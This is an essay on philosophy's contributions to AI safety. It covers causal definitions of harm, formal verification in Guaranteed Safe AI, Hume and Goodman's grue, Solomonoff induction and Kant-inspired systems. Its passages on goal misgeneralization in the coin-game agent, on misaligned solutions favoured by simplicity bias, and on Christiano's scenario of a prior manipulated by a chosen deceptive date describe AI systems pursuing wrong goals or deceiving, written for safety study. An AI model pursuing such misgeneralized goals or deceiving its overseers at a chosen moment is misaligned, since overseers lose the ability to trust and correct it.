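A hypothetical disease kills half of the people who have it. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20. Of 100 untreated patients, 50 would live. Treatment 1 leaves those 50 alone and saves 30 of the others, so 80 live. Treatment 2 also leaves 80 alive, but half of the 20 people it kills would have recovered without it. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in expected utility always equals benefit minus harm. Here that change is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1), so a system that maximizes expected utility ranks them equally.

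Changing the reward does not fix this in general. If a hospital's software counts a death under treatment 2 as somewhat worse than a death under treatment 1, it will choose treatment 1, as a doctor would. But suppose the drugs change, so that treatment 1 now kills some patients and treatment 2 merely fails to work on some. Eighty in a hundred still recover on either drug, so the records look the same as before. The software goes on choosing treatment 1, and ten patients in every hundred die who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues prove a much more general result about objectives that can be calculated from records of situations, actions and outcomes alone. As long as the user's preferences depend to some degree on outcomes, for any such objective there is a possible change in the world after which it favours needlessly harmful actions, even if the system retrains on data from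 the changed world.

They also applied the definition to a published statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In that model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90 per cent and benefit by only 2 per cent. This is a calculation, not a patient trial, but it shows that the definition can change a decision.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) responds more directly to Bradley's counterexamples. It defines an event as harming someone if the outcome is worse than a default level of well-being and the event, compared with some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. When testing for causation, we can hold some facts fixed at what actually happened. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused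 his death and harmed him. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so he didn't fall below his default and Batman didn't harm him.

The paper's main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. It swerves into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. If the default utility is 1, the car harmed Bob. But doing nothing would have left him at 0, so under the paper's definition the car did not "strictly" harm him. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the model includes that third option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but Bob and the manufacturer can use it to identify exactly what they disagree about.

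Each group then attacked the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues described a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient who has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default action is to prescribe that drug, the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues answered that the natural default is no treatment. They also described a drowning soldier whose officer can try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and a second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had tried. Yet if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved him, so under Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed him.

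The case clearly passes the product and risk tests. It also does fairly well on the safety test, since *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites the second definition as a candidate for a safety specification. But Joseph Halpern is an author of both papers, so the citation isn't independent uptake.

The difference test gives a more mixed result. By 2000, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl had worked out the mathematics of a closely related quantity, the probability that an outcome would not have happened without its cause. Richens and colleagues say that theirs was the first formal definition of harm built on causal models, and they got it by translating the philosophers' account. Perhaps a statistician who knew only the maxim "first, do no harm" would have written down the same formula. That is less plausible for the second definition, by Beckers and colleagues, which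 adapts one by the philosopher Thomas Bontly and adds features to deal with philosophers' counterexamples. But Beckers and colleagues say that a talk by Jonathan Richens prompted them to look carefully at harm. Philosophy probably did make a difference here, though some of its influence was indirect.

### What a proof leaves out

Guaranteed Safe AI, the programme that cites the definition, would require an AI system to come with a mathematical guarantee. The programme has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The guarantee holds only relative to the model and the specification.

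Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a verifier can prove that it does. Someone has to notice that an empty list isn't what they wanted, because the proof shows only that the program meets the specification. They can then fix the specification by also requiring that the output contain the same items as the input. One could write the intended meaning down formally and prove that the specification matches it, but then someone would have to check the new formula too. Eventually a person has to read a formal statement and judge whether it expresses what she meant.

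Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, that people dispute its edge cases, and that Goodhart's law applies to any measurable proxy for it. They rank specifications on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context). Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3.

Errors in the world model are easier to reason about than errors in the definition of harm. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably stays safe for *n* steps in the model will stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 37 per cent after a thousand steps. That is alarmingly low, but it can at least be calculated. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the programme's side, adds that a monitor can compare the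 model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a more cautious system when they diverge. The monitor may miss an error in the definition of harm, because the model's predictions can all be correct even when that definition is wrong.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal verification hasn't solved the problem and has "just moved it around a bit". He distinguishes between the properties people care about, the specification, the program and reality, and sees a substantial gap at each step. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A genuine photograph can badly mislead people when it is shown out of context, so it isn't clear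 what a specification against misinformation would forbid.

Dickson also argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would take something like simulating a whole human body over years. In 2022 researchers managed to simulate twenty minutes of one very simple cell. A commenter called the argument a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something narrower, a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. The commenter is right about the proposal. But people want a machine that can't make anything dangerous, and the narrower specification can be stated because it covers less than that. A newly designed virus, for example, won't be on its list of pathogens.

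The reply to the critics points out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions that could be wrong, and that this one makes them explicit. This is a fair defence, because critics could not have used the drowning soldier case against a definition of harm that existed only in a trainer's intuitions.

### If machines write the proofs

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. If proofs become easy to produce, the hard part of verification will probably shift from proving claims to stating them.

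It probably will to some extent. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one a mathematician had in mind. Mathematicians can usually check this by reading, because they share exact definitions of most of their terms, but nobody has an exact definition of harm. Not all proving is about to become easy. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model, with a few billion adjustable numbers, far too large for verification tools to handle.

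Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to train AI systems to translate informal mathematics into formal statements. The training would accept a translation as correct if the formal statement, like the informal original, can be proved and helps prove other things. In Carnap's terms, this uses fruitfulness as evidence of similarity. It may work well enough in mathematics, but a useful concept can still differ from the original, as the zoologists' extremely useful concept of fish differed from what a whaler meant by the word.

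They also suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticize them, and look for cases where two candidates give different results. Bradley did much the same work with the cannonball, and a machine might do it faster. It could have found the drowning soldier by searching for a story that involves harm under one definition but not the other. The story counts against one of the definitions only because people who hear it think the officer did the soldier no harm.

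## What does Hume's problem of induction mean for safety guarantees?

A guarantee of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose starts from a world model, and the evidence for a world model is a record of what has happened so far. Hume's argument, published in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), applies to reasoning from that evidence. It has roughly four premises.

1. Any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones.
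2. Logic alone can't prove this assumption, because we can imagine nature changing its course without contradicting ourselves.
3. Experience can't support it, because any inference from experience already relies on it.
4. There is no other kind of argument for it.

So no argument supports the assumption. Hume thought people make such inferences out of habit and can't help it, and he didn't tell anyone to stop.

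Suppose engineers run a system 3,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. If its failure rate were one in a thousand, the chance of 3,000 safe runs would be about 5 per cent, so they might report with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. The calculation is right if the runs are independent and the system meets the same mix of situations after release as it did in testing. The 3,000 runs don't show that the mix will stay the same. Another 30,000 safe runs would let the engineers report a lower limit on the failure rate, but wouldn't make that assumption any more certain.

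### Grue

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a further difficulty. Call an object "grue" if someone observes it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue. The record therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though they disagree about emeralds first seen after the date. A blue emerald dug up then would resemble the old ones perfectly well, in being grue, so Hume's first premise doesn't even say what to expect. (Saul Kripke's "quus" has the same form but concerns meaning.)

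*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) explains how Goodman's problem differs from Hume's. Goodman accepts that nobody can justify expectations about the future, and asks why we treat only one of the two statements as a legitimate conjecture. We can't answer him by calling "grue" contrived because its definition includes a date, since which words need a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would then find "green" contrived, because they would have to define it as grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise.

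Scorzato points out that this trick works on any theory, because one can invent a symbol Ξ that packs all of the theory's assumptions into the single statement Ξ = 0, which looks as simple as a theory could be. He proposes counting only formulations whose basic quantities someone could measure directly, with ordinary error bars. He also reports that no solution has won wide acceptance in seventy years.

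Briggs (2015), in *The Problem of Grue Isn't*, argues that there is no problem to solve. We expect emeralds to stay green because we expect whatever makes them green to keep doing so, and we know of no cause that would turn them blue on a set date. We do know of a cause that changes the colour of leaves in autumn, so a grue-like prediction about them is correct. Goodman could reply that we learned about causes by induction too. Briggs's answer is still useful for safety because it shows what knowledge is missing. A test records only what a trained network did, so engineers usually don't know what causes its good behaviour or when that cause might stop operating.

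### What Solomonoff took from Carnap

Carnap hoped that logic could at least determine how strongly evidence supports a prediction. In the 1950 book where he explained explication, he looked for a function c(h, e) that gives the degree to which evidence e confirms hypothesis h. This requires a prior probability for every way the world might be, and making them all equally likely prevents learning from experience. For example, if each of four emeralds can be green or not, there are 16 possibilities. After three green emeralds, two equally likely possibilities remain, so the chance that the fourth is green is still one half. Carnap preferred to give equal probability to each possible *number* of green emeralds and divide it equally among the arrangements with that number. Four greens then gets 1/5, while three greens followed by a non-green emerald gets a quarter of that, or 1/20. After three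 green emeralds, the chance that the fourth is green is therefore 4/5.

Ray Solomonoff studied the logical basis of probability with Carnap while he was a physics student at the University of Chicago. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg reports in his doctoral thesis, *Universal Prediction* (2018), that Carnap's archive holds four pages of technical notes from March 1951 headed "R.J. Solomonoff". When Solomonoff published his theory of prediction in 1964, he used Carnap's notation to state its aim, which was to find the degree of confirmation that one string of symbols will follow another. He later said that he had liked two of Carnap's ideas: making predictions directly from data without first choosing a scientific law, and describing the universe as one long string. He disliked Carnap's prior, which depended heavily on the language used for the description, and his own idea was to use computability,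 replacing that prior with one defined by a general-purpose computer.

Votsis, in *Philosophy of Science and Information*, calls Solomonoff's theory a "direct result" of problems Solomonoff first met as Carnap's student. This is good evidence that the theory grew out of Carnap's work, but it is harder to tell how much difference Carnap made. Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, so that part would have appeared in the 1960s anyway. Carnap's influence probably mattered most in turning the measure into a prior for making predictions.

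### The prior and its bound

Imagine feeding a general-purpose computer random bits as its program. Any particular program of length L comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so short programs are much more likely than long ones. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string *x* is the chance that the computer's output begins with *x*:

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*).

The sum runs over every program *p* that produces such an output, except programs that only add bits to one already counted. The predicted probability of a next symbol is the probability of *x* followed by that symbol, divided by the probability of *x*.

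The result behaves like a weighted average over all the hypotheses a computer can express, with a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ for a hypothesis whose program is L bits long. If "all emeralds are green" takes 10 bits and "all emeralds are grue" takes 20, the prior odds are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1024 to 1, in favour of green. Until the date arrives, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the odds don't change.

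A theorem bounds this method's loss. Suppose a predictor loses −log₂ *q* bits when it gave probability *q* to what actually happened, so it loses nothing if it was certain of the right answer and one bit if it guessed fifty-fifty. However long the sequence, the vote's total loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight *w* by at most −log₂ *w*. This holds because the probability that the vote gives to any sequence is a sum that includes *w* times the probability that the hypothesis gives. The sum can't be smaller than that term, and taking logarithms gives the bound. The vote therefore loses at most 10 bits more than someone who knew from the start that emeralds were green, and at most 20 bits more than someone who knew they were grue.

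This result is strong because it holds whether emeralds are green or grue, but it limits only the total loss, not when the loss occurs. For example, a predictor might consider only these two hypotheses, with their weights rescaled to sum to one, in a world where emeralds are grue. Up to the date, both hypotheses imply that the next emerald will be green, so the predictor is certain of green and always right. The hypotheses disagree about the first emerald after the date. The predictor gives blue a probability of only 1/1025, so it loses about ten bits at once, and it never makes another mistake. Losing ten bits over a lifetime is an excellent record for a forecaster, but the bound would not prevent a disaster if the one bad prediction was that a reactor's cooling pump would keep working.

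### Which language?

The program lengths of 10 and 20 bits assumed a language in which "green" is a basic word. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the lengths swap and the odds become 1 to 1024. Given the same emeralds, the predictor now predicts that the next ones will be blue. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes this as a choice between a "natural" and a "gruesome" computer, and finds nothing in Solomonoff's theory that favours the natural one.

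The usual reply is the invariance theorem. One general-purpose computer can run programs written for another if it first reads a translator. If a translator takes *c* bits in either direction, the shortest program for a string is at most *c* bits longer on one computer than on the other, and the two priors for any string differ by a factor of at most about 2ᶜ. As the data grow, *c* stays the same, and the predictions of the two computers almost surely converge.

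With finite data, the size of *c* matters a lot. A translator of 1,000 bits would be a very short program, but it allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If each observation is twice as probable under the true hypothesis as under its rival, it takes a thousand observations to cancel that factor. If the two hypotheses agree until some date, no number of observations before then will cancel any of it. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that if we fix two computers first, the difference in complexity per symbol approaches zero as the sequence grows, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose two computers that disagree about its complexity by any amount. A developer deciding whether to release a system is in the second situation, because the sequence is already given. Solomonoff himself long considered the dependence on the choice of computer a serious flaw, but he eventually accepted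 that choice as a subjective part of the method. Carnap had made a similar concession by 1952, when he replaced his single function with a range of them.

Sterkenburg had already criticized another claim, that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. The argument for this claim is that Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity, measured by program length, and are provably reliable, so favouring simplicity leads to the truth. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg 2016) answers with a theorem that these predictors are exactly the Bayesian mixtures of all "effective" hypotheses with effective weights. Hypotheses and weights are effective if a computer can approximate their values from below. Any Bayesian mixture converges on the truth if the truth is one of its hypotheses. The predictors' reliability therefore comes from the assumption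 that the truth is effective, rather than from their preference for short programs.

Neth's own criticism starts from the fact that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior. Defenders of the prior reply that computers can approximate it. Neth shows that this reply conflicts with the reply about convergence, using an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published against Carnap in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also produce a sequence on which the predictor never does better than guessing. It does this by running the predictor at each step and choosing a symbol to which the predictor assigns no more probability than the other. For example, a predictor that always gives both symbols equal probability will never learn to predict 0000… Two approximations can fail on different sequences, so each may rule out something the other allows, and their predictions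 may then never converge, even on the same evidence.

Putnam's argument is a strong case for the claim of limits. He proved that no program can learn every pattern that a program can produce, a definite result that could have been false. Neth mentions that a similar result appeared in statistics in 1985, 22 years after Putnam's, which is some evidence on the difference test. In 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that Solomonoff's predictions are harder to compute than his prior. A computer can't even approximate them steadily from below. Sterkenburg later found a simpler proof in the style of Putnam's.

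### Patterns that people can't see

W. V. Quine's practical answer to Goodman was that evolution shaped our senses so that green things look alike to us and grue things don't, because noticing green things helped our ancestors survive. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks what happens when the learner has no such evolutionary history. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to fool a network. In the best-known case, a network labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence after a change too small for people to see.

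Researchers first thought that such networks had memorized noise. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial images and found that they classified ordinary new images well. Removing the features that people can't recognize made networks harder to fool but also less accurate, so those features carry real information about ordinary pictures. The networks were projecting a pattern that fits the past data as well as ours does, and an attacker can choose images for which the two patterns give different labels. Buckner asks which of these features are real features of the world and which are artifacts of the method, like lens flare in a photograph, and calls for a theory to distinguish them. The question is a good one, but the experiment was machine learning research and came before Buckner's discussion of Goodman.

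Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a computation needs, suggests another way to choose between vocabularies, but it doesn't favor "green" over "grue". Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, includes both Hume's problem and grue among the puzzles the theory can help clarify, though he doesn't claim that it dissolves them. The choice of language can affect how hard learning is. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in the 1980s that, under a standard conjecture, some logical patterns are intractable to learn if the answer must take one form but easy if it may take another. But translating between "green" and "grue" only requires checking a date, so whatever is easy to learn in one language is about as easy in the other.

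### Goals that fit the training record

Langosco and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for getting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward in every training level. Moving the coin during some of the training helps, but developers first have to think of the wrong goal the agent might learn.

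To investigate which of the rivals training favours, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) examines the functions that small networks compute when their parameters are set at random. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, measured with a standard compression algorithm. The resemblance to Solomonoff's prior is striking, but Sterkenburg warns against making much of it. Any prior favours whatever some compression scheme makes short, so the finding identifies one bias but does not show which data it suits.

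Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply a theorem about Bayesian learning to a simple but misaligned solution and a more complex, aligned one. After *n* examples, the negative logarithm of the weight on each solution and its close variants is approximately

*n* × (average loss) + λ × log *n*,

where λ is lower for simpler solutions and the lower total wins. Suppose the aligned solution has a λ higher by 10 and an average loss lower by 0.01. After 1,000 examples it gains 10 from its accuracy and gives up 69 for its complexity, so the misaligned solution wins. After 10,000 it gains 100 and gives up 92, and the aligned solution wins. But if both fit the training data equally well, as in the coin game, the accuracy term never helps, and the simple solution's lead keeps growing with more data of the same kind. Real training is not exactly Bayesian, and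 nothing in the theorem says that the misaligned solution will be the simpler one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that researchers need to understand the structure inside the network, which is close to what Briggs's reply about causes would recommend.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a stranger possibility in 2016. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. If those beings worked out that someone was making important decisions with Solomonoff's prior, they could arrange for their universe to output the right data for years and then something false when it suited them. Such a hypothesis is like grue, except that somebody chooses the date. The bound on total loss still holds, but one well-timed error may be enough for their purposes. The argument is a thought experiment, and it is hard to say how far it applies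 to real systems. Sterkenburg points out that *any* program for making predictions counts as an approximation to some version of Solomonoff's method, so we learn very little about a network by calling it an approximation.

### Bounds on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed checking each action against every plausible hypothesis and blocking it if one of them predicts too much danger. This kind of bound on danger relies on the fact that if the true hypothesis starts with prior weight *w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ its weight never drops below δ*w*, however much data arrives.

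With *w* = 1/1025 (the rescaled weight of grue) and δ = 0.01, that floor is about one in 100,000. A guard takes the highest probability of harm given by any hypothesis above the floor. The true hypothesis is above the floor with 99 per cent probability, in which case the real probability of harm is no greater than the guard's figure. If a blue emerald would be disastrous, this guard flags the danger before the date, while an ordinary forecaster following the odds would ignore it.

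The drawback is that the guard must also consider every other hypothesis with a probability as low as one in 100,000. If there are enough of them, some will predict harm from almost any action, and the guard will block almost everything. The bound also assumes, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, that the true hypothesis starts with some positive weight. If that weight is zero, no amount of data can raise it, because Bayes's theorem only multiplies it. Putnam showed that this assumption can fail, since any prior that a computer can fully calculate gives zero weight to some sequence that a computer can produce.

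### Doesn't machine learning know this already?

Machine learning has its own results on induction, the no-free-lunch theorems, so an engineer might say it doesn't need Hume. David Wolpert proved the best-known versions in the 1990s. They show that, averaged over all possible patterns, every learning algorithm does equally well on cases it hasn't seen. For example, four emeralds, each green or not, can be arranged in 16 ways. Whatever the first three are, two arrangements remain, one with a green fourth emerald and one without, so any rule for predicting the fourth is right half the time. This is essentially why Carnap rejected equal weights for all arrangements in 1950.

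The theorem uses an average that treats every pattern as equally likely. Our world is no doubt much more orderly than that, but our reason for saying so is that it has been orderly up to now, and Hume's third premise is about that reason. His argument therefore blocks an appeal to past order as a reply to the theorem, while the theorem alone leaves that reply open. It's less clear that engineers gain much from this, because they need to know which assumptions a guarantee depends on, and they can list those without asking whether anyone could ultimately justify them.

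In a 2021 paper that draws on the philosophy of induction, Sterkenburg and the statistician Peter Grünwald disputed a common conclusion from the theorems, that all learning algorithms equally lack justification. They argued that this follows only if an algorithm is supposed to work from data alone. Many standard algorithms also take a model as input, which is a set of candidate hypotheses that somebody chose for the problem. Some of these algorithms have a justification relative to the model, because one can prove that, with enough data, they do nearly as well as the best candidate in the set. An algorithm that picked the candidate with the most errors would have no such proof.

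A safety guarantee can have the same form, so engineers can argue about the model instead of about induction in general. Sterkenburg advises thinking hard about a learning method's bias, since every method must have one. In the coin game, that would have meant asking before training what besides the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

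## Has Kant's philosophy produced anything that can be proved or run?

If every learning method must have a bias, as Sterkenburg says, somebody has to choose one, and Kant's theory of knowledge suggests one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self* describes that theory as a response to Hume as much as to anyone. In response to Hume's question about what entitles us to go beyond past experience, Kant asked what a mind must do to have experience at all. He thought the senses deliver only "intuitions", each representing one particular thing or one particular feature of it, such as the dirtiness of this jumper now. To experience a world, the mind has to bring intuitions together under general concepts, such as "jumper" and "dirty", and under rules about how things change. Otherwise we couldn't recognize anything as a jumper that was clean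 yesterday.

### The Apperception Engine

Richard Evans, a computer scientist at DeepMind, used this theory as the design for a program. In *The Apperception Engine* (2022), he argues that Kant had worked out what it means to make sense of a stream of sensory data. He expects computer scientists to object that they would have absorbed anything important in Kant by now, and he answers by building the system and testing it. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021) sets out the definitions and the program.

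The engine takes a list of sensor readings, possibly with gaps, and looks for a theory that explains them. A theory has four parts: the kinds of objects and properties, the initial facts, the rules, and the constraints. A rule determines what follows from the current facts, either now or at the next moment. A constraint specifies which facts exclude each other, for example that a sensor is either on or off. Any fact stays true until a new fact excludes it. Running the theory produces a complete history, and the theory explains the readings if the history contains all of them. The history also fills in the gaps.

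Many theories will do this for any set of readings, so the engine also requires four kinds of unity, which are its Kantian part.

1. (Spatial) At every moment, a chain of relations connects each object to every other object.
2. (Conceptual) Every property and relation appears in some constraint, as "on" and "off" do.
3. (Static) The facts at each moment satisfy all the constraints together.
4. (Temporal) Causal rules link each moment to the next.

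*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) works through a small example with two sensors, *a* and *b*. Only *b* is on, then only *a*, then both, and the pattern repeats with some readings missing. The paper gives three theories that explain this. In the first, each sensor cycles through three hidden states, and the two are out of step because they started in different states. In the second, *a* and *b* belong to a ring of three cells, one of them unseen, and each cell takes on its neighbour's previous state. In the third, the sensors move around three fixed cells, two black and one white, and a sensor is on when its cell is black.

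All three theories satisfy the four conditions and give the same past and future readings for both sensors. They differ on what would happen if someone forced *a* off when it was due to be on. In the second theory *b* would go off a moment later, and in the other two it would carry on as before. Kant's conditions don't determine which of these is correct, so the engine selects the smallest theory, which is the second (the sizes are 16, 12 and 17). As with Solomonoff's prior, a theory's size depends on the language it is written in, and Evans and colleagues designed this language themselves.

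The engine searches for the smallest theory by working through a series of templates, each of which limits the available objects and the number and length of the rules. For each template, it passes the readings and the unity conditions to a general-purpose solver, which looks for the smallest theory that satisfies all of them. When time runs out (four hours in the experiments), the engine returns the smallest theory it has found.

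### How well it did

The engine had to fill in hidden readings, and a task counted as solved only if every reading was correct. The largest set of tasks used 256 cellular automata, which are rings of cells that switch on or off according to their own state and their neighbours'. The engine solved 249 of these, although its input didn't specify which cells were neighbours. It also solved 22 of 30 tasks based on drum rhythms and nursery tunes, and 18 of 20 in which moving objects passed out of sight behind others.

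It also got 23 of 30 letter sequences, including one that people find hard:

b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b, b, e, b, …

The pattern is *b*, another letter, *b*, with the middle letter moving up the alphabet each time, though the run of five *b*s makes this hard to see. The engine's theory was that the sensor visits three unseen objects in turn. Two always show *b*, and the third moves on by one letter each time the sensor visits it. The experimenters had given the engine the order of the alphabet, but nothing else about such puzzles.

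Two small neural networks did much worse, scoring 15.5 and 3.3 per cent on the automata. Each network could train only on the sequence it was given, which held less than 300 bits of data, and Evans and colleagues say this explains the weak results. The comparison is good evidence that the engine can learn from very little data, but it doesn't show how the engine would compare with a network already trained on a great deal of other data.

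### Do Kant's conditions help?

Researchers often use ablation, which means removing one part of a system at a time and repeating the tests, to find out which parts matter. The introduction to the 2020 paper says that its tests removed each of the four unity conditions, but the paper reports results for only two of them and for the preference for small theories.

| Tasks | Full engine | No conceptual unity | No spatial unity | No preference for small theories |
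|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | 97.3% | 5.3% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Rhythms and tunes | 73.3% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 56.6% |
| Letter sequences | 76.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The engine does very badly without conceptual unity, but this has more to do with its language than with Kant. In that language, a fact stops being true only when a new fact excludes it. Without the constraints that conceptual unity requires, no fact excludes another, so a sensor that has been on stays on forever, even while it is also off. A language whose rules could delete facts directly might not need conceptual unity.

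Spatial unity is a better test of Kant's influence because nothing in the language depends on it. Removing it makes little difference, and the system gets only four fewer of the 256 automata and one fewer of the 30 letter sequences right. The rhythm scores don't change because the experimenters had already supplied relations that link the notes. Evans and colleagues say they had assumed "in deference to Kant" that the condition is useful, and they allow that some domains may not need it. Without the preference for small theories, which isn't particularly Kantian, the system gets five fewer of the 30 rhythms and tunes right.

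Spatial unity probably matters more in the binding tasks, where the engine got 17 of 20 right. In these tasks, light sensors and touch sensors respond to the same automaton. The engine cannot relate one sensor directly to another, so it can connect them only by assuming hidden objects to which both kinds are attached. This is close to Kant's idea that we find a world of objects by unifying what the senses deliver. However, the ablation results don't cover these tasks.

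A unified theory can also be false. The engine got seven automata wrong, and in each case it had found a unified theory of the readings that made a false prediction.

The engine clearly passes the tests of product and risk. On the difference test, the abstract of Evans's doctoral thesis, *Kant's cognitive architecture*, says that Kant inspired the unity conditions. But Evans and colleagues credit other central ideas to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (lasting objects that obey general laws) and to John McCarthy (hidden objects behind the readings). Kant therefore contributed less to the engine's success than the engine's name suggests.

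The engine may be useful for safety because people can read its theories and so check them, which is very hard to do with a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to be a readable theory of how the world changes. But the engine works on short sequences that someone has already turned into symbols, and it could not process even some nursery tunes in the time and memory available. The 2019 paper extends it to noisy data. It is not clear whether anyone has since used it for safety. Soeteman built two further systems from it in *Artificial Understanding* (2022), but his aim was to bring the engine closer to Kant's philosophy.

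### Kant's ethics in a theorem prover

Kant's ethics is neither epistemology nor philosophy of language, but it is a useful comparison because several people have expressed it in formal logic. Its central rule, the categorical imperative, is to act only on a maxim you can also will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle you act on, such as "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". Kant says acting on this maxim is wrong because lenders would stop lending if everyone did it.

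A programmer has to decide what goes wrong in that imagined world. On one reading, false promises become impossible because the practice of promising collapses. That reading doesn't explain what is wrong with a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep, since killing stays possible however many people do it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard proposed instead that a maxim is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone acted on it. The mother's maxim fails this test because she has to be alive to sleep, and in that world her own mother might have killed her as a baby.

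Following Korsgaard, Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) writes a maxim as (*C*, *A*, *G*), meaning "in circumstances *C*, do act *A* for goal *G*." A person wills the maxim if she does *A* whenever *C* holds. The maxim is effective if *G* comes about when she wills it and not otherwise. It is prohibited if it would be ineffective in a world where everyone wills it. Singh added this rule as an axiom to an existing logic of obligation in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can search for them.

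So that Isabelle can evaluate lying, Singh defines a lie as a maxim whose act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires someone to believe it. She also adds a "convention of trust", under which nobody believes a particular falsehood if everyone utters it. The proof starts by supposing that everyone wills the maxim and the circumstances hold. Everyone then utters the falsehood, so nobody believes it and the goal fails. The maxim is therefore ineffective when everyone wills it, and so it is prohibited. A joke needs no believer, and Isabelle proves that its maxim is permissible.

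Neither premise is a moral claim, so the program gets a moral verdict from facts plus a single moral rule. But whoever supplied those two premises had done most of the thinking. They also had to choose how to describe the act. For example, a liar called John Doe could include his name in the circumstances, so that the maxim applies only to people called John Doe. The maxim then passes the test, because people would go on trusting everyone else. Singh acknowledges that her system can't decide which circumstances are morally relevant, and that somebody has to.

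Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, leaves circumstances out of the maxim for this reason and universalizes what remains by a fixed procedure. Karli falsely promises to repay Jan in order to have money to travel. The procedure replaces Karli with everyone and Jan with someone:

∀*a*₁: Wills(*a*₁, HasTravelMoney(*a*₁)) → ∃*a*₂: Does(*a*₁, falsePromise(*a*₂)).

In words, everyone who wills to have money to travel makes a false promise to somebody. This method is more systematic, but the choice of basic words can bring back a similar problem. If the programmer's word for the goal meant "has money to visit one particular village", very few people would make false promises, and lenders might hardly notice. Goodman's "grue" raised the same difficulty for induction. Olson says the logic needs no built-in moral intuitions if it has enough non-moral background knowledge, but people still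 have to provide that knowledge in suitable terms.

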